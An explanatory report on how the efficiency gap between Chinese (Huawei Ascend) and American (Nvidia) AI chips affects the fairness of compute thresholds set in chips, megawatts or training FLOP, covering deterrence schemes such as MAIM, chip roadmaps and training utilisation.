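# Unequal chip efficiency in the United States and China and the fairness of fixed compute thresholds

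## Thresholds, chips and the measures of computing power

A compute threshold is a fixed limit on the computing resources that an AI project may use. Proposals to restrain dangerous projects set such limits in chips, in megawatts of electrical power, or in the total arithmetic used to train a model. The United States and China train their models on different chips, which complicates any arrangement between them. US export controls leave Chinese developers partly dependent on domestic chips, which do less computation per chip and per watt.

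Suppose, using invented figures for simplicity, that an American and a Chinese laboratory each train the same model over 100 days. The American laboratory needs 40,000 chips. The Chinese laboratory's chips run at half the speed and draw the same power, so it needs 80,000 of them and twice the electricity. If the two governments have agreed on a ceiling of 50,000 chips, only the Chinese laboratory breaks the agreement, even though both projects do the same computation and presumably pose the same danger. A ceiling in megawatts set between the two laboratories' power consumption would have the same effect.

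### From one chip to a training run

An accelerator is a processor built for AI work. "Chip" here means one finished accelerator package, which may hold several pieces of silicon. The usual yardstick is the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. A cluster is thousands of chips networked closely enough to train one model together. Cluster sizes vary widely. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, lists 16,384 H100s for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model and 2,048 chips of a related type for V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Elon Musk's company xAI had 100,000 H100s in one Memphis cluster by July 2024.

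A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Training FLOP is the total number of these operations used to train a model, while FLOP/s measures a chip's speed in operations per second. Clusters are so fast that their speed is easier to give in petaflop/s (PFLOP/s), or 10^15 operations per second.

A chip's rated speed depends on how many bits represent each number, so the figure means little unless the number format is given. The H100 is rated at close to 1 PFLOP/s in FP16, a 16-bit format. In FP8, an 8-bit format, its rated speed roughly doubles because shorter numbers take less work to process, but training becomes less numerically stable.

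No cluster runs at its rated speed for long, because chips wait for data to arrive from memory and some calculations cannot start until others finish. Utilisation is the share of a cluster's rated speed that goes to useful model arithmetic in real training. Erben and colleagues say it is usually 20% to 60% for language models.

These quantities combine into one formula:

training FLOP = number of chips × rated FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

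Analysts can also estimate training FLOP from the model's side, by multiplying the number of active parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six. For Llama 3.1 405B, this gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. According to the formula, 16,384 H100s at an assumed utilisation of 40% would take about 67 days to perform that many operations. This is plausible, since state-of-the-art runs usually take two to four months. The two methods rarely differ by more than a factor of two.

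The formula also shows that only a cap on training FLOP directly limits the total compute used. A cap on chips limits one term on the right-hand side, and a developer can compensate with faster chips, better utilisation or more time. A cap on power works through the same terms less directly, by restricting how many chips can run at once. Both chip and power caps limit the pace of training. With half the chips, a developer can reach the same total in 200 days instead of 100, although Erben and colleagues think it unlikely that runs will ever last more than a year.

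### A reference job

Comparisons between the two countries need a common task. The one used from here on is a training run of 10^26 FLOP, finished in 100 days at 30% utilisation. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the rated speed it needs is

10^26 ÷ (0.30 × 8,640,000) ≈ 3.86 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 38,600 PFLOP/s.

At 30% utilisation, the job needs roughly 38,600 H100s working in a 16-bit format. It would need half as many in FP8 if utilisation stayed the same. Utilisation matters just as much as the format, since the job needs about 57,900 PFLOP/s at 20% and about 19,300 PFLOP/s at 60%.

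The reference job is hypothetical, but its size is close to thresholds that regulators have used. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 FLOP in the US AI Diffusion Framework as the points where a model faces extra requirements. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models that the AI company Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP. The job is therefore large by current standards, but not extreme.

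### Treaty limits and deterrence triggers

Between rival states, a threshold can work in two quite different ways.

Under a treaty limit, both governments agree on a number and on how to count towards it, and each accepts some form of checking. A government that exceeds the number breaks the agreement. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to work on superintelligence, have drafted such a treaty, with limits on training FLOP.

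A government can set a deterrence trigger without anyone's consent, by deciding to act against a rival's project once that project reaches a certain point. It may announce the point, hint at it or keep quiet. It uses satellites, spies and whatever the rival publishes to find out how far the project has got.

Unequal chips cause different problems for treaty thresholds and for triggers. Both parties have to find a treaty threshold acceptable, and a government whose 50,000 chips do half the work of its rival's will raise the matter in the negotiations. With triggers, there may be no negotiations. In the invented example, Washington could watch for 80,000 Chinese chips and Beijing for 40,000 American ones without consulting each other, but each would need a correct idea of the other's hardware. A conversion error in a treaty gives one side a bad bargain, while an error in a trigger may lead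 a government to attack a data centre that posed no unusual threat, or to leave alone one that did.

The best-known scheme built on triggers is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in 2025 with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Its premise is that a state with sole control of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state. A rival that sees this coming will sabotage the project, perhaps covertly at first, then with open cyberattacks, and in the end with strikes on data centres or wider hostilities. If every government expects this, a bid for dominance looks much less attractive.

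MAIM's name deliberately echoes the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM the sabotage comes before the rival's project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, while the more stable ones include verification and enforcement. A trigger can thus become something close to a treaty limit.

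### The dispute over red lines

A state that threatens sabotage has to specify what would trigger it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) sets three conditions for a workable red line: the rival cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing it, the deterring state can monitor it, and the deterring state can communicate it clearly. Hendrycks's leading example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems carries out AI research with no human involvement. MIRI finds that this example meets the conditions poorly.

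One reason is that by the time such a fleet is at work, the rival may be very close to a decisive advantage. The breakout distance, the gap between permitted activity and a successful dash past the limit, may then be too short for anyone to detect the move and respond. Another reason is that automation is gradual. AI systems already speed up AI research, and each improvement speeds it up a little more, so a developer can approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney make the same complaint in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, arguing that AI development has no event as unmistakable as the launch of a nuclear missile.

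A foreign government cannot easily monitor capabilities either. Even developers struggle to predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and they can extend a model's abilities after its main training. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state would have to threaten sabotage to enforce a limit that it cannot monitor until inspections begin.

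Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence has never required precise lines. American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. Courts also apply imprecise standards such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja add that, according to projections, a recursion would need months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

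The reply is fairly convincing about precision but less so about observation. If a power grid failed, both governments would know, even if they disputed whether the failure crossed a line. But automated research inside a data centre could look from outside much like any other heavy use of the same machines.

Some researchers also doubt that states would carry out the threat. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that seems harmless, though they allow that a visible intelligence explosion might change that. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. For mutual restraint, the two sides would still need to define what each is refraining from.

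### Why planners turn to chips and power

If capabilities are hard to observe, the natural alternative is to monitor the resources a project uses. MIRI recommends drawing the line earlier, at the fabrication of advanced chips or at the concentration of computing power in data centres. Critics and defenders of MAIM hold similar views on this. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Training FLOP is harder to observe from outside than a building, but developers can estimate it before a run starts. Erben and colleagues also note that third parties, such as companies that rent out computing power, can potentially verify usage without access to a developer's secrets.

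One alternative to computing power is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt "common limits" based partly on this loss, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks, including that loss does not reflect the later stage of training, where models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A more basic difficulty for two governments that distrust each other is that loss is a number in a developer's records, which they cannot check by satellite.

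In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they divide their computing power between uses, have independent auditors check these disclosures, and then shift much of that power away from research that makes models more capable. They roughly estimate that capping such research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

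Chips are a visible, concrete basis for a threshold, but they may track risk poorly. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk that prompted it. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two possible errors. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and prepare to sabotage a project that turns out to be a national cloud service. Or they might count chips correctly but miss a new model architecture that uses them far more efficiently. DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised officials in Washington in January 2025, got much of its performance from better algorithms on comparatively modest hardware.

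Anthropic's figure adds to that worry. On LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, took it as bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, since smaller, unmonitored ones might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. The concern is reasonable, but Anthropic's statement covers most, not all, of its 2026 models, and a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days still needs about 38,600 H100s, which are hard to hide. A run of 10^25 FLOP over the same period needs about 3,900, and hiding that many is a more serious possibility.

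### What a unit buys, and who reaches the limit

If planners set a limit in chips or power, differences between American and Chinese hardware affect how much computation the limit allows each side, whether or not anyone intends it. How much computation each side gets from a chip or a megawatt depends on its hardware and on how well its engineers use it. This tends to be confused with the question of which side reaches the limit at all, which depends on how many chips each side has and how many it gathers in one place.

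The answers can contradict each other. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, estimated in late 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This ratio between two sites does not directly measure national totals, but it can be used in a second invented example. An American cluster has 200,000 chips of 1 PFLOP/s each. A Chinese cluster with 7% of that capacity has 14,000 PFLOP/s, which requires 28,000 chips at half the speed per chip. Every cluster is then capped at 50,000 chips.

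| | American cluster | Chinese cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Chips before the cap | 200,000 | 28,000 |
| Change the cap requires | Remove 150,000 | None; room for 22,000 more |
| Rated speed with 50,000 chips | 50,000 PFLOP/s | 25,000 PFLOP/s |
| Reference job with 50,000 chips | 77 days | 154 days |

Chip for chip, the cap favours the American side, which could finish the reference job in half the time if both clusters were at the cap. But when the cap takes effect, only the American operator has to switch anything off. The current Chinese cluster would need about 276 days for the job and could still grow. A Chinese negotiator could correctly object that the cap allows China half as much computation, and an American one that it restrains only the United States. How long the American objection remains true depends on how quickly China can add chips.

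## Why Chinese chips do less per chip and per watt

The invented examples above assumed that a Chinese chip ran at half the speed of an American one and drew the same power. With real chips, the gap per chip differs from the gap per watt. For the same amount of 16-bit arithmetic, a 2025 system from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, needs about three times as many chips as Nvidia's equivalent and a little over twice the electricity. Both ratios vary with the number format and the year. Much of the difference arises because Chinese chipmakers cannot buy certain manufacturing machines.

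### Lithography and transistor density

A foundry, or chip factory, prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light, a process called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Export controls keep those machines out of China, so SMIC, the country's leading foundry, uses older machines that print with deep ultraviolet light. To print features finer than one exposure allows, SMIC splits a layer's pattern across several exposures, which must line up almost perfectly. Each extra exposure slows production and adds another chance of error.

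In a 2026 study of Huawei's chips, Epoch AI does not expect Chinese versions of the advanced machines until after 2030. That would limit SMIC to 5 to 7 nanometre-class processes for the rest of the decade, though these names now label generations and no longer measure any particular part of a transistor. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Nvidia's chips, fits about 224 million with the process it uses for Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin. US sanctions bar TSMC from making such chips for Huawei. Both foundries have denser processes on the way, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's density to stay about twice SMIC's through 2030.

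TSMC can therefore fit about twice as much arithmetic circuitry on the same area of silicon. Newer processes also tend to save power, because smaller transistors need less energy to switch and signals travel shorter distances.

### Smaller dies and scarce memory

Huawei has moved to smaller dies, the individual pieces of silicon inside a chip, although larger ones could help compensate for low transistor density. The Ascend 910C, its main AI chip of 2025, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, while its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm².

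The likely reason is yield, the share of dies that work. Defects are scattered across a silicon wafer, so the chance that a die has none falls exponentially as its area grows. In Epoch AI's example, a 137 mm² smartphone die has a 70% yield, while an 800 mm² die with the same defect density would yield only 12%. By the same arithmetic, a 665 mm² die would yield about 18% and a 400 mm² die about 35%. The 400 mm² design therefore produces roughly twice as much working silicon per wafer as the 665 mm² one, but each chip is slower.

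Huawei could use large dies in the 910C because it did not depend on SMIC to make them. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) report in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that the vast majority of these chips contain TSMC silicon. Huawei got around the sanctions by buying about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through another company, Sophgo. The 950 relies much more on SMIC.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the other shortage. Stacks of HBM sit beside the logic dies and supply them with data, and a chip with too few stacks is idle much of the time. Before US controls on HBM took effect around the end of 2024, Chinese firms, particularly Huawei, stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks. Patel and colleagues also describe a way around the controls. The ban covers HBM sold on its own, but a chip that contains HBM may still go to China if its computing speed is low enough. Suppliers attach the memory to a cheap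 logic die with weak solder, which buyers in China can melt to remove the memory.

Epoch AI expects the HBM stockpile to run out in 2026, when CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce it in quantity. Logic dies are less of a problem. SemiAnalysis, the chip research firm that published Patel and colleagues' work, estimates that making millions of Ascend dies a month would use at most 20,000 of the 45,000 advanced wafers SMIC could process monthly by the end of 2025.

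The memory shortage has shaped the design of Chinese chips. Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950PR probably uses a cheaper, slower kind of memory that CXMT already makes in volume. Its memory moves 1.6 terabytes per second (TB/s), half as much as the older 910C's. Huawei markets it for the stage when a model processes the user's prompt, because that stage depends more on arithmetic than on memory. The scarce HBM goes into the 950DT, which moves 4 TB/s and is better suited to training.

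### Six chips compared

The table compares Huawei's two most recent training chips with four from Nvidia. Speeds are in PFLOP/s and are "dense" ratings, meaning they exclude a shortcut for skipping zeros that doubles some advertised figures.

| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (kW) | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.78 | – | – | 3.2 | 1.5 with share of system | 2025 |
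| Ascend 950DT | 0.55 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | No measured figure | Late 2026 |
| H100 | 0.99 | 1.98 | – | 3.35 | 0.7 chip alone | 2022 |
| B200, as used in GB200 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10 | 8.0 | 1.2 chip alone; 2.0 with share of system | Late 2024 |
| B300 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 8.0 | Up to 1.4 chip alone | 2025 |
| Rubin | – | 17.5 | 35 | 22 | – | Second half of 2026 |

(Dashes mark formats that a chip does not support natively, and figures too uncertain to include.)

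The 950DT has about half the FP8 speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping four years earlier. At FP4, the B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950DT. Silicon area accounts for a factor of about two, since each of the B300's two dies is close to the largest that a lithography machine can print, about 850 mm². The rest comes from transistor density, clock speed, the design of the arithmetic units and how much power each package can take. TSMC makes the B300 on an older process than Rubin, so density probably explains less than a further factor of two.

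Nvidia's lead is also largest in FP4. In the longer formats that developers have mostly used for training, the B300 is no faster than the B200 and only a little over four times as fast as the 950DT. The "seven times" figure is therefore better suited to comparisons of running models than to arguments about training limits.

Huawei's chips have changed in a similar way. The 950DT adds native support for FP8 and FP4, but in BF16 it is about 30% slower than its predecessor, the 910C, as one might expect from its having 40% less logic silicon. A Chinese developer who trains in 16 bits would therefore need more 950DTs than 910Cs.

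The gap narrows further when measured per dollar. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $40,000 for Nvidia's B300 and $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT. At those prices, a dollar buys 0.34 TFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) of FP4 speed from Nvidia and 0.10 from Huawei, a 3.4-fold difference. Both chips provide 0.2 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth per dollar. However, the 950DT has no authoritative price, and at $30,000 it would provide a third less bandwidth per dollar than the B300. Memory bandwidth matters more for running models than for training them, because a chip running a model has to reread the model's parameters for every token it writes.

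Which of these ratios matters depends on what a limit caps. The relevant measure is speed per package under a cap on chips and speed per watt under a cap on megawatts. Price affects what each country can afford to build, but chip and power limits are not set in dollars.

### CloudMatrix 384 and GB200 NVL72

Comparing whole systems is fairer than comparing single chips because it includes the networking that makes thousands of chips work together, which also draws power. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues compared Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 Blackwell chips in a single rack. The estimates of speed and power below are rounded, and the other figures are calculated from them.

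| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Rated BF16 speed | 300 PFLOP/s | 180 PFLOP/s | 1.7 |
| System power | About 559 kW | About 145 kW | 3.9 |
| Speed per chip | 0.78 PFLOP/s | 2.5 PFLOP/s | 0.31 |
| Power per chip, with its share of the system | 1.46 kW | 2.01 kW | 0.72 |
| Chips for 1,000 PFLOP/s | 1,280 | 400 | 3.2 |
| Power for 1,000 PFLOP/s | 1.86 MW | 0.81 MW | 2.3 |

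Huawei's complete system is faster than Nvidia's because it has more than five times as many chips. Per unit of computation, it needs 3.2 times as many chips (2.5 ÷ 0.78) and 2.3 times as much power (1.86 ÷ 0.81). The power ratio is lower because each Ascend draws about 72% as much power as each Blackwell (3.2 × 0.72 ≈ 2.3). So a cap on chips would leave Huawei's customers further behind Nvidia's in computation than a cap on power would.

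The calculations below use these two ratios, 3.2 and 2.3. Patel and colleagues' own estimate of the power penalty is slightly higher, at 4.1 times for the whole system and 2.5 times per FLOP/s, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

The gap also depends on the number format. The 910C has no native FP8 support, so a developer who switches from BF16 to FP8 doubles the rated speed of the Nvidia system but gains nothing comparable on Huawei's. The ratios would then rise to about 6.4 for chips and 4.6 for power. The reference values are therefore fair for 16-bit training but understate Huawei's disadvantage in shorter formats.

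Most 910Cs contain TSMC dies, so the comparison also does not isolate the effect of SMIC's process. It shows what Huawei could assemble in 2025 from foreign silicon, foreign memory and its own designs.

Part of the power gap also comes from Huawei's design choices. Nvidia keeps its fastest links inside one rack, where copper cables suffice. Huawei spreads them across 16 racks, which requires 6,912 optical transceivers to turn electrical signals into light and back. Patel and colleagues argue that this makes sense in China, which since 2011 has added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid. When silicon is scarce and electricity is plentiful, designers have reason to use more electricity to save silicon. A binding limit on megawatts would give Huawei a reason to design differently, and the ratio of 2.3 might then fall somewhat.

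### The successors, and what they draw

Both systems now have successors. Nvidia claims that its successor, a 72-chip Rubin rack, delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell. That figure may not hold for 16-bit training, because recent Nvidia chips have gained most in shorter number formats.

Huawei designed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD to link up to 8,192 chips. The version it showed in July 2026 had 1,024 chips and a rated FP8 speed of 1,000 PFLOP/s, according to *华为全联接大会* (董, 2026), a report on Huawei's annual conference. The first cluster built on Ascend 950DT chips began work in November 2026, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026).

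The older pair is still useful because much of the older hardware is in service and no measured power figure for the 950DT or its SuperPoD appears to be public. Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had deployed more than 1,000 systems based on the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

The nearest substitute is Huawei's specification for the Atlas 350, a plug-in card with a lower-grade version of the 950PR. Huawei lists it at under 600 W and 0.425 PFLOP/s in BF16. At 600 W, the card delivers 0.71 PFLOP/s per kilowatt, compared with 1.41 for the H100 and 2.08 for the B200 at their rated power. By this rough measure, the newer Ascend needs almost three times as much power as a B200 for the same 16-bit work.

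That figure suggests that Huawei's move to the 950 has not closed the power gap, but it can't replace 2.3. It uses the card's maximum rated power, and the card may draw less in practice. It also covers a whole card, leaves out the network between cards, and is for a chip with different memory from the 950DT.

### Where the gap is heading

Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead per chip to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, and Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. One of these forecasts deserves more confidence than the other.

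The ratio depends heavily on launch dates. Rubin, at 35 PFLOP/s in FP4, is 17.5 times as fast as the Ascend 950, at 2 PFLOP/s. Rubin Ultra, a faster version, would also be 17.5 times as fast as the Ascend 960, at 4 PFLOP/s, if it reached the top of Epoch AI's forecast range. But Huawei has moved up the 960's launch since that forecast, and Epoch AI notes reports that the densest Rubin Ultra systems have been delayed to 2028. For much of 2027, the relevant comparison may be between Rubin and the 960, with Rubin about 9 times as fast.

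In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025), speaking as Huawei's rotating chairman, laid out a roadmap in which the Ascend 960 doubles the 950's speed and the 970 doubles it again. Fortune (2025) reported that the 960 was planned for the end of 2027 and the 970 for the end of 2028. In September 2026, Huawei moved up both versions of the 960, the 960DT to the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR to the third. Compared with Nvidia's chips, Huawei's claimed figures leave the following gaps in rated FP4 speed.

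| Period | Huawei's chip | Nvidia's chip | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Ascend 950: 2 PFLOP/s | B300: 13.5 PFLOP/s | 6.75 |
| Late 2026 | Ascend 950: 2 PFLOP/s | Rubin: 35 PFLOP/s | 17.5 |
| 2027 | Ascend 960: 4 PFLOP/s | Rubin: 35 PFLOP/s | 8.75 |
| Late 2028 | Ascend 970: 8 PFLOP/s | Rubin Ultra: 38 PFLOP/s (Epoch AI's median) | 4.75 |

The last row favors Huawei, because Nvidia plans to begin shipping a further generation, Feynman, in 2028. Even so, the gap more than doubles and then halves within about a year because the two companies release chips at different times. If a treaty fixed one conversion rate between Chinese and American chips, that rate would be wrong for much of the time the treaty was in force.

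Huawei's lag in years is steadier, at about four years for both the 950DT and the 970. The 950DT falls short of a chip from 2022, and the 970, due in late 2028, would roughly match the B200 of late 2024.

Huawei's roadmap has recently been reliable on dates. The 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026 and the 950DT was running by the end of the year, both as planned. The speeds are less certain. TechNode's figures for the new 960 system, 8,000 PFLOP/s of FP8 from 4,096 chips, work out at about 2 PFLOP/s per chip, as Xu promised. However, Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* that the 960PR will have double the expected FP4 speed. If that means 8 PFLOP/s instead of 4, Rubin's lead over it would be only about 4.4 times. Launching the chips early also will not give customers large systems right away, because the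 960 systems go on sale only in the third and fourth quarters of 2027.

Huawei's plans come closest to Nvidia's current products in memory. According to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), the 960DT will have 9.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, more than the B300's 8 TB/s but less than half of Rubin's 22 TB/s. That assumes Huawei can get enough HBM of the right quality.

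### More silicon per package, then stacked logic

Doubling speed in each of two generations makes a chip four times as fast, but very little of that gain can come from better transistors. Epoch AI expects Huawei's Ascend 960 to use the same SMIC process as the 950, and the 970 to use one only about 20% denser. Most of the gain will have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Both are risky because larger dies fail more often and a faulty package wastes everything inside it.

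If Huawei doubles the silicon in a package, it halves the number of chips needed for a given job, but the transistors still use about the same energy per operation. The chip ratio could therefore fall considerably while the power ratio hardly changes. A cap on chips is now harder on Chinese developers than a cap on power, but by 2028 the reverse could be true.

Per-chip comparisons also depend on what counts as a chip. Nvidia announced its Rubin rack in 2025 as the NVL144, counting dies, and renamed it the NVL72 in 2026, counting packages. A limit that counted packages would give an advantage to whichever company could fit the most silicon into each package.

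Better networking can save some power without better transistors. Huawei says that the new optical parts in its 960 system save more than 550 kW across 4,096 chips. That is about 134 W per chip, or roughly a tenth of the power a CloudMatrix system draws per 910C chip.

Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack two or more layers of logic, bonded face to face, in the area of one, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031, using layers made on SMIC's older processes. The first folded chip is for smartphones, and Huawei reports that it is 54% denser than its predecessor and uses 41% less power.

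Stacking dies is much harder for an AI accelerator than for a phone chip. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 W, while an Ascend draws hundreds, and the heat from one layer has to escape through or around another. Yield is an even bigger problem. If 70% of phone dies work, about half of two-die stacks will contain two good ones. For 800 mm² dies with the same defect density, the share is between 1% and 2%, before counting bonding failures. Epoch AI does not expect a folded Ascend until 2030.

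Export controls interfere less with this plan than with lithography. They leave most of the tools for aligning and bonding wafers unrestricted, which is probably one reason Huawei chose this route. They do cover much of the equipment for making the vertical connections between layers, and they place limited restrictions on the machines that thin the wafers. According to Epoch AI, those restrictions matter most for raising yields and for going beyond two layers, which the 2031 target requires. Washington could also tighten the rules on bonding tools before then.

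Nvidia is likely to stack logic first. Its Feynman chip should combine two layers from TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process, for an effective density of over 500 million transistors per square millimetre. Huawei will still be using a single layer of SMIC's next process, which offers about 137 million. Stacking could eventually bring Huawei close to Nvidia in transistors per package. It would improve power efficiency less, because the transistors in each layer would still be 5 to 7 nm-class devices. Epoch AI expects the finished chip to be less efficient than one made on a true 1.4 nm process.

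## From rated speed to speed in real training

The ratios of 3.2 for chips and 2.3 for power compare rated speeds, so they hold in practice only if American and Chinese developers reach the same utilisation. Comparisons of more similar measurements suggest that American developers reach higher utilisation. Huawei reported 30% on its own chips in 2025, which is higher than the 21% an American company reported on Nvidia's B300 in November 2026, but the two companies measured different things.

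### What keeps chips waiting

Developers work out utilisation from a run's throughput:

utilisation = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ (number of chips × rated FLOP/s per chip)

Anything that slows the processing of tokens lowers utilization. Memory can do this by making chips wait for data. It can also be too small to hold all the intermediate results that training produces and the chip needs again later. The chip then discards some of them and recalculates them, and the repeated arithmetic doesn't count as useful.

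Communication between chips also slows training. Developers split a large model across many chips, which exchange results at every step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the overhead of sharing parameters as about 10–15% on 64 chips. Splitting the layers into four consecutive stages adds about 15–25% idle time, because some stages wait for others. Mixture-of-experts models create even more traffic. They send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts, which reduces arithmetic but requires moving tokens between chips.

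Failures also slow training. Reflection, the American company behind the 21% figure, trained a 501-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 6,144 B300s, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The run recovered from interruptions 103 times in 21.9 days. The median restart took 9.7 minutes, and the cluster then needed about another half hour to return to 90% of its normal speed. Only 77% of the time went into work that contributed to the final model, although part of the loss came from 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for something else.

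Reflection's 21% applies to steady running and leaves most of this out. The average over all training steps was 18%, and multiplying that by 77% gives about 14% for the whole period. The size of the model and its training data imply about 13%. The reference job assumes 30% over a full 100 days, which looks optimistic for a model of this kind.

### How Huawei links its chips

In Nvidia's 72-chip rack, every chip can send 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s) to the others, even when all of them send at once. Outside the rack, the speed drops to 100 GB/s per chip, so developers try to keep the heaviest traffic inside. Huawei's CloudMatrix links a larger group of 384 chips, at 400 GB/s each. Developers have to divide a model into more pieces when the chips are weaker, and a larger group lets more of those pieces exchange data quickly.

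Huawei can't keep the speed of data between chips uniform across the 8,192 chips of an Atlas 950 SuperPoD. It groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the system. Neighbouring chips have short, direct links, but data for a distant chip crosses several shared links, any of which may be congested. Huawei's figure of 1 TB/s per chip is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and a distant chip may receive it much more slowly. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well the system works, such as the total bandwidth between its two halves.

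Mixture-of-experts models suit this design fairly well because developers can spread the experts over many chips and the messages between them are small. The software still has to keep most of the traffic local.

Even a few hundred chips can lose a lot of time to communication. In *HyperParallel-FSDP*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 505-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 384 Ascend 910Cs in Huawei's Atlas 900 A3 system. The chips spent 31.4% of each step waiting for communication, mostly for tokens to reach experts. They were computing for 65.1% of the time, but utilisation was only 19.1%, so while computing they did useful work at about 29% of their rated speed. This was partly because the run recalculated intermediate results in nearly every layer to save memory.

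### CANN, CUDA and DeepSeek's failed run

CUDA is the Nvidia software that developers use to program its chips, and CANN is Huawei's equivalent. CANN mainly lacks CUDA's long history with demanding users. Leading AI companies have pushed Nvidia's chips to their limits and exposed bottlenecks, which Nvidia could then fix in its software or its next chip. CANN first appeared in 2018, and Epoch AI still considers it years behind. Outside developers have also built their tools around CUDA. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) reports that Huawei had to spend a lot of time adapting to software written for Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek released its own software for running models on Ascend in December 2026, but that does not solve the problem for training.

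DeepSeek had earlier tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

Huawei has done better with its own models. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes how the company's Pangu team trained a 718-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Utilisation started at 18.9%, on about 4,000 chips, and rose to 30.0% after the team rewrote much of the software. The largest gain came from speeding up the ordinary processors that assign work to the AI chips. The team also designed the model to suit the hardware, simulating about 10,000 configurations before choosing one. A developer who chooses an architecture for other reasons may get lower utilisation.

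*ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison, training the same one-billion-parameter model on two Nvidia H100s and on two Huawei Ascend 910s. With standard software, utilisation was 48.5% on Nvidia's chips and 40.2% on Huawei's. AI coding agents then wrote new training software for each, raising utilisation to 50.8% and 46.4%. Nvidia's relative advantage in utilisation fell from 21% to 9%, so a good part of the original gap seems to have come from software that agents can now improve fairly cheaply. But a run on two chips hardly tests the network that connects chips in a large cluster, and the batch settings also differed.

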